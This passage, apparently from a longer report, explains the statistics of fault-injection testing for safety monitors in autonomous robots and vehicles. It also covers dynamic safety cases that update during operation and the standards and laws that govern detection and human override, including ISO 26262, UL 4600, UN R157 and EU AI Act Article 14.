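0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.0495

That is just under 5%, and for any higher miss rate it would be lower still. The result therefore supports a miss rate below 1% at 95% confidence. After 298 trials the figure would still be slightly above 5%, so 299 is the minimum. In general, the number of trials *n* needed to support a miss rate below *p*, with no misses, is:

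*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

For small *p*, the number of trials required with no misses is roughly 3/*p*. Allowing one miss would raise the requirement for a 1% limit from 299 trials to 473, provided the engineers chose the larger number in advance.

A separate monitor is attractive because it can reduce the testing needed to support a safety claim. Suppose a company wants to show that its robot hits someone less than once in a million hours. Testing the complete robot would take about 3 million hours without a collision. If the robot's network creates a danger less than once in 1,000 hours, and the monitor misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 of those dangers, the combined rate is also below one in a million. Supporting the first figure takes only about 3,000 hours of testing, and supporting the second takes about 3,000 trials. Nearly all of this reduction in testing comes from assuming that the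 network and the monitor fail independently, which the tests don't check.

The results of the 299 trials apply only to faults like those injected. If 10% of real faults are of a kind nobody thought to inject, such as a scanner slowly drifting out of alignment, and the monitor misses them all, its true miss rate is at least 10%. More trials of the original faults would not reveal this.

The trials must also be independent. Replaying one recorded fault 299 times through the same software would give the same result every time. If the engineers use only ten streets and the result depends entirely on the street, they effectively have ten trials, which can show only that the miss rate is below 26%. The engineers must also confirm that each fault took effect. In tests of the DiMuRe robot-arm system, researchers could confirm this for only a small share of the disturbances.

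Repeated attempts can also weaken the result. A monitor with a 1% miss rate has about a 5% chance of passing the 299-trial test by luck. If a team tests 14 versions with this miss rate, the chance that at least one passes is about 50%.

An injected fault can closely match what the detector looks for. For example, in *ReSonAte*, Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2021) added blur, glare and black patches to a simulated car's camera images. Their detectors for blur and blocked lenses scored 99% and 97% on F1, which falls with both misses and false alarms. But the detector for blocked lenses looks for connected black pixels covering more than 15% of the image, and the patches injected in the main tests were black and covered 15% to 30%. Real mud may be brown, half transparent or scattered in spots, so the 97% score is weak evidence of how well the detector would find it.

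### Safety cases that change during operation

A safety case describes the robot and its surroundings as they were when engineers wrote it. Later the scanner ages, the company retrains the network, and the council puts café tables on the pavement. Some researchers therefore connect the safety case to the monitors, so that the case changes when its assumptions stop being true.

Hartsell and colleagues estimate the current risk from a diagram of threats and barriers. A threat is an event such as a person stepping in front of the car, and a barrier is anything that might prevent the resulting harm. With two barriers that succeed with probabilities *b*₁ and *b*₂, the collision rate is:

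collision rate = threat rate × (1 − *b*₁) × (1 − *b*₂)

Suppose people step in front of the delivery robot 10 times a day, and the network and the monitor each prevent 99% of the collisions that reach them. The robot would then hit someone about once every 1,000 days. If mud on the camera cuts the network's figure to 90%, the rate rises to about once every 100 days. If heavy rain also cuts the monitor's figure to 90%, it rises to about once every 10 days. When the estimated collision rate exceeds a preset limit, the system marks the safety claim as invalid and takes a precaution, such as stopping.

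In the simulated driving tests, the estimates correlated strongly with the number of collisions, and each calculation took 0.3 milliseconds. The formula assumes that the barriers fail independently once the system has accounted for known conditions. It can handle rain if engineers have measured how rain affects each barrier, but not a shared cause that no monitor detects. The estimates came from prototypes that crashed fairly often. Hartsell and colleagues acknowledge that a mature system would provide far fewer failures from which to calculate the probabilities.

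*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) proposes linking monitors to individual claims. If a monitor detects that an assumption no longer holds, or confidence in a claim falls below a limit such as 0.95, the system would reopen that claim for review. After a software update, engineers would sort the claims into valid, invalid and uncertain, and use estimates of cost and importance to decide which evidence to replace first. So far, the researchers have built only the part that works before deployment. When a formal model of a nuclear inspection robot or its results change, their tool rewrites the corresponding part of the argument.

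Companies can also track a whole fleet. Wagner and Carlan (2024), in *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework*, attach safety performance indicators to claims to show when a claim may be false. For the delivery robot, a useful indicator would be the number of times its bumper touches something before the monitor has raised an alarm. The count could reveal a problem long before anyone is hurt, as Waymo's drives into closed lanes did. Wagner and Carlan suggest that a violated indicator might justify grounding the fleet while engineers look for the cause.

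*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) argues that keeping a safety case up to date by hand is slow and leads to inconsistencies, and it favours more automation. *Understanding* (2026) raises the opposing concern that safety cases are becoming detached from the understanding people need to make responsible decisions. A tool can rewrite an argument within seconds of an update, but someone still has to work out whether the new version justifies keeping the robots on the street.

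In *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, a paper for a 2026 safety symposium, Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) conclude that assurance for AI-based autonomous systems still falls short of what engineers achieve for conventional safety-critical systems. They trace the gaps to the causes of uncertainty in the assurance arguments. They make the modest and probably fair claim that their proposed extensions to conventional methods, if combined in one framework, "may go some way" to reducing the gaps.

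### What standards and laws require

No single rule covers the whole loop. The two ISO standards and UL 4600 are not themselves laws, though regulators and customers may expect companies to follow them. The UN regulation binds manufacturers in the countries that apply it, which do not include the United States.

| Rule | Scope | Main demands on the loop |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 (2018) | Faults in the electrical and electronic systems of road vehicles | Detect dangerous faults and reach a safe state within the fault-tolerant time interval |
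| ISO 21448 (2022) | Road-vehicle functions that can cause harm without a fault | Find the situations that trigger dangerous behaviour and show that the remaining risk is acceptable |
| UL 4600 | Autonomous products, including driverless vehicles | Argue for safety in a safety case, and monitor whether its claims remain true |
| UN Regulation No. 157 | Cars that keep their lane on motorways while the driver's attention is elsewhere | Detect failures and limits, ask the driver to take over, and perform a minimal risk manoeuvre if there is no response |
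| EU AI Act, Article 14 | High-risk AI systems | Let people notice anomalies, override the system and stop it safely |

ISO 26262 comes closest to setting a numerical target for detection. For the strictest class of electronic hardware, the usual target is that no more than 1% of the relevant failures, weighted by how often they occur, can directly cause harm with no safeguard to prevent it. This figure covers only random hardware failures, so an assessor could not use it to judge a network that overlooks pedestrians while its hardware works correctly. ISO 21448 covers that problem, and the Uber and Cruise crashes both fit its scope better.

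According to Wagner and Carlan, ISO 26262 requires a safety case that brings together the evidence from development, and a plan for maintaining the safety case when the system changes. ISO 21448 provides example arguments for a safety case. UL 4600 relies largely on prompts about what engineers should have considered. These help engineers catch hazards they forgot, but the company still has to decide how much evidence is enough.

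The UN regulation is more specific about timing. If the driver doesn't respond to a request to take over, the car must start a minimal risk manoeuvre, but it must wait at least 10 seconds after the request unless there is a severe failure. Hawkins and colleagues cite experiments in which drivers needed around 35 seconds to steer steadily after taking control. A driver could therefore respond within the 10 seconds and still drive badly for some time afterwards. UN negotiators have also drafted a broader regulation for automated driving, based on a safety case, an audit of the manufacturer's safety management and reporting from vehicles in service.

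Article 14 of the EU AI Act gives people a role in several stages of the loop. The people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, detect anomalies, interpret its output and decide not to follow it. They must also be able to halt it in a safe state, with a stop button or a similar control. The article mentions the tendency to rely too much on automated output. A safety case that relies on this oversight needs evidence that people notice failures and act in time. The experiments with pilots and autopilots suggest that a clear display and a stop button will not be enough.

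The Act leaves most requirements for road vehicles to separate vehicle legislation. Its high-risk duties were originally due to apply from August 2027 to AI that serves as a safety component in other regulated products, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying that date by up to a year. Under either date, Article 14 did not yet bind the makers of such products in December 2026.
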